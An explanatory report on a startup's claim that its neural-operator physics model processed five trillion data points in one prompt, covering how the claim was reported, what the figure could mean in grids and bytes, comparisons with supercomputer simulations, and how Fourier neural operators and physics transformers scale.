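# Accelerated Understanding's five-trillion-data-point prompt: what was tested, how such a query is run, and how to judge it

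## What the company said it tested, and what it left out

Accelerated Understanding is a San Francisco startup that builds artificial intelligence to predict physical processes, such as how heat spreads through a computer chip. It launched publicly on 25 August 2026. That day, Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported in *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus* that, according to the company, its model "in tests handled 5 trillion pieces of data in a single prompt". A prompt is everything a user gives a model for one query.

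The founders are Anima Anandkumar, a professor of computing and mathematical sciences at Caltech who has also worked at Amazon and Nvidia, and Benedikt Jenik, an AI infrastructure engineer. They are married and started the company in early 2024, according to *Anima Anandkumar bets on physical AI to solve science's hardest problems* (2026), a profile in the Indian newspaper Business Standard. They turned down an offer to help lead Project Prometheus, a company that Jeff Bezos backs. The offer letter, which Reuters saw, included a combined 35% stake for the couple.

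Anandkumar (2026), in *How Do We Build AI to Push the Frontiers of Scientific Discovery?*, argues that science has plenty of ideas and that testing them is the slow and expensive part. An AI that only proposes more ideas adds to the backlog of untested ones. A model that could predict how an experiment will turn out would make many experiments unnecessary, but an engineer who skips an experiment because of a prediction needs to know how wrong the prediction might be.

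### The basic terms

A field is a physical quantity that has a value at every point in space and time, such as the temperature inside a chip. Density, velocity and pressure are also fields. The Simons Foundation's *These New AI Models Are Trained on Physics, Not Words* lists all three among the contents of the Well, a 15-terabyte dataset on fluids and similar systems that the Polymathic AI team compiled.

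A field has values at infinitely many points, so a computer stores it at a finite set of points called the grid. A data point is one number in the input or output, usually the value of one quantity at one place and one time. A single grid point can hold several data points. In a flow of air, it might hold five, which are the density, the pressure and the three components of the velocity.

The laws of physics tie these values together. For heat in a uniform solid the law is

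∂T/∂t = α (∂²T/∂x² + ∂²T/∂y² + ∂²T/∂z²)

where T is the temperature, t is time, x, y and z are the three directions in space, and α is a constant that is large in materials through which heat spreads quickly. In words, a spot that is cooler than its surroundings warms up, and the bigger the difference, the faster it warms. An equation like this, which relates a field to its rates of change in space and time, is a partial differential equation, or PDE.

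A conventional simulation solves the PDE by arithmetic on the grid. The program starts from known temperatures, uses each point's neighbours to calculate how much that point will change over a short interval, updates the whole grid, and repeats. Finer detail takes much more computation, because halving the spacing in three dimensions multiplies the number of points by eight and often requires shorter time steps.

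A neural operator avoids much of this stepping. It is a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers (its parameters) that developers tune on examples until its outputs are right. Each example is a pair of fields, such as the heat sources in a chip and the temperatures they produce. After training, the network computes an output field directly from a new input field. Summify's *Why Transformers Hit a Wall the Moment Physics Shows Up*, a machine-made summary of a podcast interview with Anandkumar, describes neural operators as treating inputs and outputs as continuous functions. The same trained network can therefore work on grids of different resolutions, while ordinary networks need inputs of a fixed size.

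Language models process text in units called tokens, which are often parts of words. A model's context length is the number of tokens it can take in for one query. Most language models use the transformer, an architecture from Google that compares each unit with the others. Accelerated Understanding does not use the transformer, but its founders still apply the term "context length" to physics data, where the unit is apparently a grid point.

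### Who said what

Dastin attributes the five trillion to the company but makes three other statements without attribution. He writes that the figure is some 5 million times what the flagship models of Google and Anthropic typically take in, that this is like reading *War and Peace* 5 million times in one sitting, and, in the opening sentence, that a lone computer might not cope with the information involved. The founders may well have suggested some of this in the interview. The comparison with Google's and Anthropic's models also sets numbers from a physical field against tokens of text, which are different units.

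Other outlets blurred these attributions. Christian Daily International's *Startup builds AI that predicts nature instead of language* (2026) credited the founders with the remark about one computer. To Vima, a Greek news outlet, put the 5-million multiple in the same sentence as the company's claim, so that it reads as part of it. By late October, Business Standard was reporting the five trillion as fact, in nearly the same words as Reuters but without "says". Sify, a technology site, did keep "they say". NDTV's *AI Founders Turned Down Bezos' Billions To Build Physics-First Model* is the Reuters text from a syndicated feed. All of this coverage appears to take the five-trillion figure from one interview, so the six reports count as one piece of evidence for it.

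"Handled" is also vague. A program could fairly be said to have handled an input if it read the data, ran to the end and returned an output of the right size, even if the output was wrong. Dastin reports nothing about how accurate the test's output was.

### What the founders added

Anandkumar and Jenik said more in a joint interview on Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers. The figures below come from Summify's *Faster Chips Designs That Don't Melt*, a machine-made summary of the episode, and are best taken as approximate because they may contain errors. Summify's summary of Anandkumar's solo interview, for example, gives the name "ForecastNet" for FourCastNet, the weather model described in Latent Space's *We have foundation models for language, not for physics*.

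According to Summify, the company has used inputs with a context length of about one trillion in training and five trillion at inference, that is, when running the trained model to get an answer. If that is right, the test input was about five times the size of the training inputs that the founders mentioned. The increase along each axis can still be modest. For example, a grid with 1.5 times as many points along each of four axes has about five times as many points in all (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1). The extra points could have described the same region in somewhat finer detail, or covered a larger region or a longer stretch of time at the same level of detail. Those would be different tests, and a network might pass one and fail another.

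The summary also mentions models of up to a trillion parameters. Parameters are a fixed part of the network, while context length measures the size of a query, so the use of "trillion" for both is a coincidence or possibly a slip in the summary. It is unclear whether the trillion-parameter model ran the five-trillion test.

The founders went further than Dastin's "might not" about a single computer. They said that a single data sample can be too large for an accelerator (an AI chip with its own memory) and even for a node (one computer holding several accelerators). The company therefore had to write its own system for dividing samples among machines.

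The founders described the data as four-dimensional, with three dimensions of space and one of time, and said that the model takes them in without compression. Video models often shrink their input first by averaging pixels or grouping neighbouring pixels into patches. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, for example, each unit the model processes stands for 256 pixels. By the founders' account, their model skips this step, so the five trillion would be a count of the raw data. Even so, a network that accepts every value does not necessarily use every value, because that depends on what its layers keep.

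The founders reserve the five-trillion size for the most complex problems and consider coarser grids sufficient for early design work, so a typical customer's query would presumably be much smaller. They also said that one large model trained on several areas of physics does better than a separate model of the same size for each area. That would be an important result for a company that wants a single model for all of physics, but the summary has no figures for it.

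### Customers and status since the launch

Dastin reports that the company is looking for business customers first, and the founders named semiconductors and energy as their starting markets. In October, Anandkumar told Business Standard that the company was already working with chip makers on new designs. Chip layout is difficult because heat and other physical effects cause problems as manufacturers pack more transistors into less space. She declined to name the firms, so outsiders cannot ask them whether the predictions were accurate or whether any of their work came near five trillion data points.

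Anandkumar also declined to discuss funding. She told Dastin that computing providers had supplied clusters of hardware to develop and run the model, but would not name the providers. Nvidia did not answer when Reuters asked whether it was backing the company.

Much more is public about Anandkumar's earlier work than about the new model, and press accounts tend to mix the two. Caltech's *Animashree (Anima) Anandkumar* credits her with inventing neural operators, while Dastin says only that she "helped pioneer" them. The Caltech profile also says that her AI weather model is tens of thousands of times faster than physics-based forecasting and runs at leading weather agencies. This line of work goes back to Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented her neural operator research at a company conference in 2021, about three years before Accelerated Understanding existed. TIME's *The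 100 Most Influential People in AI 2026* (2026), published two days after the launch, lists her under her Caltech title.

Business Standard adds a medical example. Anandkumar's team wanted a catheter that would stop fluid from flowing backwards and carrying bacteria with it. The team simulated different triangular shapes inside the tube before printing and testing the best design, which reduced bacterial contamination a hundredfold.

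These are good reasons to think that neural operators are useful and that Anandkumar knows how to build them, but they are weak evidence about the five-trillion run. Latent Space notes that anyone can now make short-range forecasts with her weather models on consumer-grade graphics chips (GPUs). A query too big for a whole node raises problems that those forecasts don't, such as how to synchronize many machines.

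### What has not been disclosed

Neither the Reuters report nor the podcast summary has the details that an engineer would want before relying on the test. The following are missing:

- The physical problem. Heat in a solid block smooths itself out, so a fairly coarse grid soon captures most of what there is to know. Turbulent air has structure down to very small scales. Five trillion data points of the first would be a much easier test than five trillion of the second.
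- The shape of the grid, meaning how many points lay along each axis and how many quantities the model tracked at each point.
- The hardware. Without the type and number of accelerators, nobody can tell whether a customer could repeat the run or whether it took a cluster that few firms could rent.
- The run time, and whether it includes loading the data and writing out the answer.
- The cost, for the run itself and for a conventional simulation of the same problem. The commercial argument depends on the gap between the two.
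- The number format. Storing each value in fewer bits saves memory and loses precision, so the same five trillion values can be a heavier or a lighter load.
- The error. A useful figure would state how far the output was from a trusted answer, and where the trusted answer came from. At this size a conventional simulation may have been too expensive to run, in which case the company may have had nothing of equal detail to compare with.

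The company has not defined a piece of data, so the unit of the headline figure is also unclear. In her solo interview with Latent Space, Anandkumar said that industrial problems begin at "a few hundred grid points" in each dimension, and that this leads to a context length of hundreds of billions or even a trillion. Her wording suggests she was counting grid points, but 500 points along each of four axes make only 62.5 billion. Five quantities at each point would make 312.5 billion numbers, which is within her range. She may have been counting those numbers instead, or speaking loosely.

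With five quantities per grid point, five trillion points would hold 25 trillion numbers, while five trillion numbers would fill only one trillion points. It is also unclear whether the total covers the input, the output or both, since Dastin describes a model that can "take in and produce" information on this scale.

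## Converting five trillion data points into grids, bytes and tokens

Five trillion data points are easier to compare with other quantities when expressed as a grid resolution or an amount of memory. The company has not described its grid, so any particular grid is an illustration, but the arithmetic narrows down what the test could have been.

### Points along each axis

If a grid has the same number of points along every axis, five trillion points come to about 1,495 per axis in four dimensions (three of space and one of time), because 1,495⁴ ≈ 5 × 10¹². A snapshot of a single moment has only the three space axes, so it would have about 17,100 points along each. If the company counted each stored value as a data point and each grid point holds five values, the grid has only one trillion points, which is 1,000 per axis in four dimensions or 10,000 in three.

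The axes don't have to be the same length. A block with 2,000 points along each direction in space and 625 moments in time also has exactly five trillion points.

Anandkumar told Latent Space that a few hundred points per dimension already make hundreds of billions, so she was almost certainly counting points in time as well as space. Three dimensions would give too few, since even 900 points per axis make only 729 million. In four dimensions, 562 points per axis make 100 billion and 1,000 make a trillion. It seems natural to read the five trillion in the same way.

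With four axes, a large increase in the total number of points can add only a little detail. Going from 562 to 1,495 points per axis multiplies the total by 50 but makes the grid only 2.7 times finer. On a chip 15 millimetres wide, 1,495 points would sit about 10 micrometres apart, and more than a hundred modern transistors would fit side by side in that gap. A query of this size could show how heat spreads across the whole chip, but not distinguish single transistors.

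### Input and output

Many questions in physics have a small input and a large output. For example, an engineer might give the model the starting temperatures throughout a block and ask for the temperatures at every later moment. On the grid with 1,495 points per axis, the starting state has 1,495³ points, or 3.3 billion, and the whole history has five trillion. The engineer would supply less than a thousandth of those five trillion points.

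Other questions have an input as large as the output. If the heat from each part of a chip changes over time, the heat sources are also a field in space and time. The model would then take in five trillion values and return five trillion more, or 2.5 trillion each way if the company's figure counts both input and output.

| What the query contains | What "5 trillion" counts | Points per axis | Numbers in | Numbers out | Storage at 4 bytes each |
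|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state in, history out, one quantity | Output points | 1,495 | 3.3 billion | 5 trillion | 20 TB |
| Starting state in, history out, five quantities | Output numbers | 1,000 | 5 billion | 5 trillion | 20 TB |
| Starting state in, history out, five quantities | Output points | 1,495 | 17 billion | 25 trillion | 100 TB |
| History in, history out, one quantity | Input points | 1,495 | 5 trillion | 5 trillion | 40 TB |
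| History in, history out, one quantity | Both sides together | 1,257 | 2.5 trillion | 2.5 trillion | 20 TB |
| One moment in, one moment out, one quantity | Input points | 17,100 | 5 trillion | 5 trillion | 40 TB |

The public statements are consistent with all six readings. Dastin's word "prompt" suggests that the figure counts the input, but his phrase "take in and produce" covers both input and output. Summify's summary has "trillion-context input during training and 5 trillion-context inference", which applies the word "input" only to the smaller figure. That summary is machine-made, however, so its wording deserves little weight. The founders' remark that one data sample can overflow a node doesn't settle the question either, because a training sample normally includes the output field as well as the input. The single-moment reading is the least likely, since the founders describe their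 data as four-dimensional.

### Storage

Scientific programs commonly store a number in eight bytes (double precision) or four (single precision), and AI systems often use two (half precision). Five trillion numbers therefore take up 40, 20 or 10 terabytes. At four bytes each, one query would be larger than the 15-terabyte Well dataset.

Each node of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has 512 gigabytes of GPU memory. Twenty terabytes would fill about 40 nodes, not counting the extra memory needed for the network's internal channels. The starting state has 3.3 billion values and takes up about 13 gigabytes. It would fit in the 96 gigabytes of fast GPU memory on a single Nvidia GH200, an accelerator that also contains an ordinary processor.

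Whether two bytes are enough depends on the method of calculation. *Simulating many-engine spacecraft* (Wilfong, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) compares the same simulation of rocket exhaust in all three formats. The double- and single-precision results looked identical. With half-precision storage the plumes looked different because rounding errors set off the flow's natural instabilities sooner, but the team still considered the result faithful to the flow. The standard method used for comparison became unstable even at single precision. A neural network has different numerical weaknesses from a conventional solver, so these results do not transfer directly to one.

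### The comparison with language models

Dastin's multiple of 5 million implies that the flagship models of Anthropic and Google typically take in about a million tokens, which is plausible for the period. A May 2026 article in Machine Herald (2026), a site that publishes machine-written news, has the byline "Claude Opus 4.7 (1M context)", which refers to a version of Anthropic's model with a context length of one million tokens. A year earlier, Wang, Choi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *ORBIT-2* that language models could handle more than a million tokens.

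The multiple depends on the model chosen. A context length of two million would halve it. In May 2026 the startup Subquadratic announced a language model with a context length of 12 million tokens (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Five trillion is about 420,000 times that number. Machine Herald reported that some researchers were curious and others suspected vaporware, and that the company had not disclosed its test conditions. One of its published scores was for RULER 128K, a test of long inputs that, going by its name, uses about 128,000 tokens, or 1% of the advertised length.

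The comparison to reading *War and Peace* 5 million times is fairly accurate. English translations run to roughly 570,000 words, or about 760,000 tokens by the common rule of thumb of four tokens for every three words. Five trillion tokens would therefore be 6.6 million copies. Dastin seems to have assumed that the novel fills a one-million-token prompt, which makes the 5 million figure slightly low.

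Five trillion tokens of English would take up about as much disk space as five trillion single-precision numbers. A token averages about four characters, which take four bytes as plain text, and a single-precision number also takes four bytes.

It breaks down when one asks how much new information each unit adds, because neighbouring values in a smooth field largely repeat one another. Suppose the temperature in a block rises and falls once, as a single smooth wave, along each of the four axes, and only every tenth point is kept along each 1,495-point axis. That leaves one point in ten thousand, or about 500 million. Drawing straight lines between these points recovers the missing temperatures to within about 0.1% of the wave's height. Keeping one word in ten thousand of *War and Peace* would leave 57 words, too few to reconstruct the novel.

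Turbulence is less repetitive. Where eddies are almost as small as the grid spacing, a value may differ a good deal from its neighbours, so discarding it loses information. Weather lies somewhere in between. Wang and colleagues' model can cover smooth regions of a map with large patches and detailed regions with small ones, which in one example cut the number of patches by a factor of seven. The amount of information in five trillion values therefore depends largely on the physical problem.

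The amount of computation also depends on input length differently in the two kinds of model. In a standard transformer, the number of comparisons between units grows with the square of the input's length. An input 5 million times as long would require 25 trillion times as many comparisons, which is why Anandkumar told Latent Space that all the world's computing power would not be enough. A neural operator does not make those comparisons. The multiple of 5 million is therefore a fair sign that the company's model is a different kind of program, but a poor measure of how much more the model can do.

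### Conventional simulations of the same size

Conventional simulations are a closer comparison, because they also work with physical values on a grid. P. K. Yeung, a professor of aerospace engineering at Georgia Tech, and his colleagues passed five trillion grid points years ago with turbulence simulations that calculate the motion down to the smallest eddies. In the talk *Extreme Events and Extreme Computing*, Yeung (2021) described a cube with 18,432 points along each side, more than six trillion in all, and referred to a 2019 conference paper for the details.

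The group has since moved to Frontier, a supercomputer with 9,408 nodes. *GPU-enabled extreme-scale turbulence simulations* (Yeung, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a cube with 32,768 points per side, or just over 35 trillion in total, which needs at least 4,096 nodes. The same program ran a cube with 16,384 points per side on 512 nodes. That cube has 4.4 trillion points, close to the startup's five trillion.

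These totals are for a single moment. If the startup's grid had 1,495 points along each axis of space and time, it had 3.3 billion points at each moment, and Yeung's largest cube has about 10,500 times as many. The number of points in space determines how small an eddy the grid can show.

Because the full-resolution grid was so large, Yeung's team could simulate only short stretches of time on it. The researchers ran longer simulations on coarser grids, switched to the finest grid for brief bursts, and averaged over many of these bursts, according to OLCF's *The new frontier of fluid turbulence simulations* (2026). Some of the results are now public in the Johns Hopkins Turbulence Database, so outside data at a scale beyond five trillion points exists for at least one kind of flow.

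The largest flow simulations are bigger still. Wilfong's team was a finalist for the 2025 Gordon Bell Prize, an annual supercomputing award, with a program that simulates the exhaust of a rocket with many engines. Each grid cell holds five numbers, for density, energy and the three components of momentum. On Frontier, Wilfong and colleagues reached 200 trillion cells, or one quadrillion numbers, which is 200 times the startup's figure. They also ran the program on El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California. LLNL's *Gordon Bell finalist team pushes scale of rocket simulation on El Capitan* reports more than 100 trillion grid points and 500 trillion numbers for that machine.

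The main purpose of those runs was to measure how well the program scales up. A smaller run from the same project is more useful for judging the five-trillion-data-point prompt, because its physics, hardware and duration are public. It simulated 33 rocket engines firing together, with 600 cells across each engine's outlet. The grid had 3.3 trillion cells and thus 16.5 trillion numbers. The run took 16 hours on about 9,200 GH200 accelerators, or about 147,000 accelerator-hours. Earlier simulations of interacting rocket plumes had included at most seven engines and about 10 million grid points.

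The timings that Wilfong and colleagues published can also be used to estimate roughly what a conventional program would need to produce a history of five trillion numbers. In the case with 1,000 points per axis and five quantities at each point, one moment has a billion cells. These fit on a single GH200, since the team put about four billion on each. The program needs roughly 3 nanoseconds per cell per time step, so each step takes about 3 seconds. If it takes ten steps between recorded moments, the 1,000 moments require 10,000 steps, or about eight and a half hours on one accelerator. Writing 20 terabytes to disk would add to that, and some problems need far more steps or more work per step.

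Given this estimate, it matters what the five trillion figure counts. If it counts the values in an output history, a conventional program could produce as many overnight for some flows, and the company could have run one to get a trusted answer to compare with its own. The neural operator would then be worth using only if it were faster or cheaper at the same accuracy. If the figure counts the values at a single moment, a conventional run would need a large part of a supercomputer, and a neural network that replaced it would save much more.

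According to 赵 (2026), in *祝贺！十人中国超算团队摘下2026年戈登·贝尔奖*, the 2026 Gordon Bell Prize went to a Chinese team for a quantum-chemistry calculation on the part of an enzyme that turns nitrogen into ammonia, rather than for a larger flow simulation.

### Other trained models

Five trillion data points is exceptional for a trained neural network, since published examples are much smaller. One of the largest is ORBIT-2, from Oak Ridge, which turns the coarse output of climate models into finer maps, a task climate scientists call downscaling. ORBIT-2 is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. According to Wang and colleagues, the longest previous input for a vision transformer was 188,000 tokens. ORBIT-2 reached 4.2 billion, about 22,000 times as many.

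They managed this by avoiding most of the comparisons that make transformers require so much computation. The program divides the map into overlapping tiles, gives each tile to a separate GPU, compares patches only within a tile, and joins the results. Wang and colleagues argue that this does little harm to downscaling, because the fine detail at any spot depends mostly on the coarse values nearby. A problem in which distant regions affect one another would be harder to divide into tiles.

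Five trillion is about 1,200 times 4.2 billion, but a patch is a different unit from a data point, so it is fairer to count the values on the map. ORBIT-2's finest maps cover the globe at a resolution of 0.9 kilometres, which takes about a billion points on a latitude-longitude grid. Even with 20 quantities at every point, that would be 20 billion numbers, and five trillion is 250 times as many. ORBIT-2 dates from May 2025, so a larger model may well have appeared since, but the gap is wide enough that the startup's test would probably still stand out.

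The published results for ORBIT-2 also show that a record sequence length implies little about accuracy. A small version of the model, with 9.5 million parameters, processed the 4.2 billion tokens, while the 10-billion-parameter version reached 671 million. The main accuracy scores come from maps of the continental United States at a resolution of 7 kilometres, almost eight times coarser than the finest global maps. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with observations, the model scored 0.98 for precipitation and 0.99 for temperature.

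## How a neural operator takes in a grid of any size

Accelerated Understanding has not published its model's architecture. Dastin mentions "a more generally capable form of neural operator", and Summify's summary describes the design as based on neural operators but does not name the kind. The best-documented kind is the Fourier neural operator, or FNO, which Anandkumar and six co-authors introduced in 2020. The company's model may differ from it in important ways, but the FNO shows how one set of weights can work on a grid of any size, and the trade-offs involved.

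### One layer, step by step

A field on a grid is a sum of waves of different lengths, called modes. The Fourier transform calculates how much of each mode the field contains, and the inverse transform adds the modes up to recover the field.

An FNO begins by turning the physical values at each grid point into a longer list of internal numbers, the channels. Li, Kovachki and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations*, used 32 channels for problems in two dimensions. Four layers then update the channels, and a final step converts them back into physical quantities. Each layer computes

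v_new(x) = σ( W v(x) + F⁻¹( R · F v )(x) )

where

- x is a grid point, and v(x) is the list of channels at that point;
- F is the Fourier transform and F⁻¹ is its inverse;
- R holds one matrix of learned weights for each mode that the layer keeps, and this matrix rescales the mode and mixes its channels;
- W is a learned matrix that mixes the channels at a single point, and is the same at every point;
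- σ is the nonlinearity, a simple function of one number at a time. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero.

The layer keeps only the modes with the longest wavelengths and sets the rest to zero, a step called truncation. The term with F and R is the global path, because changing the field at one point changes the waves, which affects every other point. The term with W is the pointwise path.

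For example, a metal ring has four grid points at temperatures 6, 2, 2 and 2, and the layer has one channel. These temperatures are the sum of three waves: a constant, a wave with one crest around the ring, and a wave that alternates from point to point. The layer keeps the first two and drops the third. R multiplies the constant by 1 and the one-crest wave by 0.5, and W is −1.

| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 |
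|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Constant | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One-crest wave | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Alternating pattern (dropped) | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Global path: constant × 1 + one-crest wave × 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Pointwise path: temperature × −1 | −6 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Sum of the two paths | −2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After ReLU | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In physical terms, the sum means that the hot point cools by 2, each of its neighbours warms by 1, and the far side of the ring stays the same. A conventional simulation gives the same result if each point moves halfway towards the average of its two neighbours in one time step. ReLU then removes the cooling, but a real layer has many channels. A second channel with all the signs reversed would keep the cooling and remove the warming, and the next layer could combine the two.

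In a real network, training sets the weights. The entries of R are complex numbers, so they can also shift a wave sideways, as happens when a current carries heat along.

A neural operator can handle time in two ways, and Li and colleagues tested both. The stepping version predicts the next moment from the previous ten and repeats. The whole-history version treats time as another axis and computes every moment at once, which is closer to the four-dimensional data that Accelerated Understanding's founders describe. On the most viscous of the test flows, the whole-history version had an error of 0.9% and the stepping version 1.3%. On less viscous flows with only 1,000 training examples, both had errors above 15%, and the stepping version did better.

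### Why the weights fit any grid

If the same ring has eight points and the temperature is still the sum of the same three waves, the readings are 6, 4.41, 2, 1.59, 2, 1.59, 2 and 4.41. The constant is still 3 and the one-crest wave still has a height of 2, so the same two weights apply. The global path again gives 4, 3, 2 and 3 at the four original points, with intermediate values at the new ones. The pointwise path multiplies eight numbers instead of four by −1. R applies to waves and W to channels, so neither depends on the number of points.

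According to the guide *Fourier Neural Operators Explained* (Duruisseaux, Kossaifi and Anandkumar, 2025), the number of weights in R is the product of the numbers of modes retained along each axis, times the square of the number of channels. For example, with 32 modes per axis in four dimensions and 64 channels, there are 32⁴, or about 1.05 million, modes. Each mode has a 64 × 64 matrix of weights, so each layer has about 4.3 billion complex weights. A complex weight consists of two ordinary numbers, but when the field has only ordinary values, half the modes mirror the other half. The program then needs to store only 4.3 billion ordinary numbers, which take up 17 gigabytes at four bytes each.

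The same 17 gigabytes would work for a grid of a million points or one of five trillion. The million-point grid has 32 points per axis, the fewest that can hold all these modes. Duruisseaux and colleagues advise at least twice as many points per axis as modes, which would mean at least 17 million points. With 256 channels, each layer would have 69 billion weights, and 15 such layers would have about a trillion. The trillion parameters in Summify's summary are thus plausible for a network of this type.

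Li and colleagues demonstrated this by training an FNO on flows with 64 × 64 points in space and 20 moments in time, then running it on 256 × 256 points and 80 moments without retraining. This increased the total from about 82,000 points to 5.2 million. Five trillion is about a million times larger still. An FNO that can run on a finer grid is not guaranteed to be as accurate on it.

An FNO can't directly take in an irregular mesh, such as one around a car, because the fast method for computing a Fourier transform needs evenly spaced points. The mesh has to be converted first. The transform also treats the field as if it repeated beyond its edges, so the left side of a chip would border the right side. Li and colleagues found that the pointwise path compensated for this in their tests. Duruisseaux and colleagues recommend adding a margin of extra points around the field. Lengthening every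 axis by a tenth adds 10% more points in one dimension and 46% more in four.

### The cost at five trillion points

In the general theory of neural operators, a layer calculates how strongly every point influences every other point and adds up the influences, which takes n² calculations for n points. Li and colleagues avoided this by assuming that the influence depends only on the displacement between two points, so a heat source affects a spot one millimetre to its right the same way anywhere on the chip. With that assumption, the sum becomes one multiplication per mode. The pointwise path and the nonlinearities then have to account for places where the material or the geometry differs.

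Most of the remaining work is the Fourier transform. The standard algorithm, the fast Fourier transform, takes roughly 5 n log₂ n operations, or about 10¹⁵ for five trillion points. A layer with 64 channels needs a transform and an inverse transform for each channel. Multiplying by R adds negligible work.

A transformer compares every unit with every other in a step called attention, and five trillion units make 2.5 × 10²⁵ pairs. Each layer runs several sets of comparisons, called heads, in parallel, and a head typically describes each unit with about 128 numbers. Comparing one pair and using the result then takes about 512 operations. The table gives the time at 10¹⁸ operations a second, roughly the speed of the Frontier supercomputer.

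| Calculation on five trillion points | Operations | Time at 10¹⁸ per second |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier transform, one channel | 10¹⁵ | 0.001 seconds |
| Whole FNO layer, 64 channels | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ | 0.2 seconds |
| Attention between all points, one head in one layer | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 400 years |
| Attention between patches of 16 points per axis, one head in one layer | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 3 seconds |

These minimum times cover only the arithmetic. At four bytes per number, the 64-channel layer's internal data would take up about 1.3 petabytes, and moving that much between machines during the transform takes much longer than the arithmetic.

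Anandkumar told Latent Space that the world's computing power could not run a transformer at this scale. In practice, she is right for attention between all points. Ten thousand machines as fast as Frontier, working together with perfect efficiency, would need about two weeks for a single head in a single layer, and a large transformer can have a thousand or more heads across its layers. She was speaking of inputs of up to a trillion points, which would take a twenty-fifth as long but still be impractical.

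The exception is the last row of the table, where the transformer first groups the points into patches 16 points wide along each of the four axes. Each patch covers 65,536 points, so only about 76 million patches remain. The arithmetic for a thousand heads would then take about 50 minutes at Frontier's speed. Her claim therefore does not hold for a transformer that shortens its input first.

### Physics transformers that shorten their input

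Researchers have built many such transformers. In one set of tests, *Universal Physics Transformers* (2024), an early example, condensed a simulated flow first into 2,048 points and then into 512 units, whatever the size of the original mesh. Later models take in much larger meshes, and researchers have published error figures for them.

*P3D* (Holzschuh, Kohl and colleagues, 2025), from the Technical University of Munich, comes closest to the patches in the table. It uses a convolutional network, which combines each point with its near neighbours, to condense the field before applying any attention. In the version with a component for long-range effects, one unit stands for a block of 32 × 32 × 32 points. The team ran P3D without that component on turbulence, using a grid with 512 points along each side, or 134 million points and 400 million numbers per step.

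Holzschuh and colleagues also trained P3D and several other models on 14 kinds of PDE at once. On blocks of 128 × 128 × 128 points, the largest P3D had an average normalized error of 2.1%, compared with 4.8% for AFNO, a model related to the FNO. On smaller blocks, the largest P3D had an error of 2.5%, compared with 8.4% for an FNO with compressed weights. The Fourier transform treats a block as if it repeats at its edges, but these blocks were cut from larger simulations and did not repeat. That may have put the Fourier models at a disadvantage, though they would have the same disadvantage in many industrial problems.

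Transolver-3, from Tsinghua University, groups points by their physical state instead of their location. *Efficient Neural Surrogates for Linear Radiation Transport on the Lattice and Hohlraum* (2026) explains that the original Transolver gives each mesh cell a set of weights over a fixed number of groups, so cells in a similar state contribute to the same group. The network then uses these weights to average the cells into one unit per group. Attention runs only between these units, and each cell receives a mixture of the results according to its own weights. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of cells.

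Each unit comes from a sum over cells, so a program can process the mesh in chunks and add up the contributions. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Transolver-3* that this gives exactly the same result as processing the entire mesh at once. They used this method to predict the airflow around cars on meshes of 160 million cells, with a single A100 (an Nvidia GPU from 2020). Each prediction took 260 seconds and 6 gigabytes of memory. The errors were 3.7% for pressure on the car's surface, 4.1% for air velocity, 5.7% for pressure in the air and 5.9% for friction on the surface.

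If the time kept growing in proportion to the size of the mesh, five trillion cells would take one A100 about 94 days, or a thousand of them a little over two hours. Nobody has shown that Transolver-3 would be accurate at that size, where every long-range influence would still have to pass through the same small set of units. But the calculation shows that a transformer could "handle" five trillion data points in Dastin's loose sense of the word.

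AB-UPT takes a third approach, in which a small sample of the points, called anchors, use full attention and every other point attends only to the anchors. According to *AB-UPT for Automotive and Aerospace Applications* (2025), the original tests included meshes of up to 140 million cells. *CarBench* (2025), a comparison of models for car aerodynamics, reports a training time of less than six hours on one H100 GPU. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, AB-UPT's errors on the car data ranged from 3.8% to 7.3%. Papers on newer designs claim better results than AB-UPT's. One such design, presented in *GeoTransolver* (2025), supplies every layer with information about the object's shape.

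The same tests included GINO, a neural operator that uses Fourier layers, and its errors ranged from 13% to 45%. The meshes were too large for GINO, so Zhou and colleagues ran it on separate chunks, which loses much of the benefit of a global path. But the original Transolver was also run on chunks, and its errors were between 5% and 9%. On current public evidence, compressed attention performs at least as well as Fourier layers on problems like these. The largest of these inputs is still about 31,000 times smaller than the five-trillion-data-point prompt.

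### What truncation leaves out

An FNO would also fit the founders' description of a model that takes in uncompressed data, but each of its layers compresses the data by truncation. A grid of five trillion points has five trillion Fourier coefficients, one for each mode. The illustrative layer keeps 1.05 million of them, or about one in 4.8 million.

On the 15-millimetre chip from the earlier example, the global path keeps only waves with at most 16 crests from one side to the other. The shortest of these is about a millimetre long, although the grid points are only 10 micrometres apart.

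A ring with temperatures of 5, 3, 1 and 3 contains the same constant and the same one-crest wave as a ring with 6, 2, 2 and 2, but lacks the second ring's alternating pattern. The global path gives 4, 3, 2 and 3 for both, so a network with only a global path would make the same prediction for both rings, even though its input included every number in each.

By this measure, the patches in the earlier calculation compress the data less than the FNO layer does, because they leave 76 million units to exchange information over long distances, compared with about a million modes. But the FNO also has a pointwise path that runs at full resolution, while each patch must compress 65,536 points into one unit unless the network has a way to bypass that step. A model without patches therefore doesn't necessarily use more of its input.

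In four dimensions, doubling the number of modes kept along each axis multiplies the number of weights by 16. Keeping half of the 1,495 modes along each axis would take about 1.3 quadrillion weights per layer. The weights can be stored more compactly, though. In *Multi-Grid Tensorized Fourier Neural Operator for High-Resolution PDEs* (2023), Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues built the weights of all the layers from one much smaller set of numbers. On turbulent flow, their network used over 150 times fewer weights than an ordinary FNO and had less than half the error. The software that Duruisseaux and colleagues describe also has an option to use a single weight per channel and mode instead of a matrix. With 64 channels, this reduces the number of weights by a factor of 64, but the global path can no longer mix the channels.

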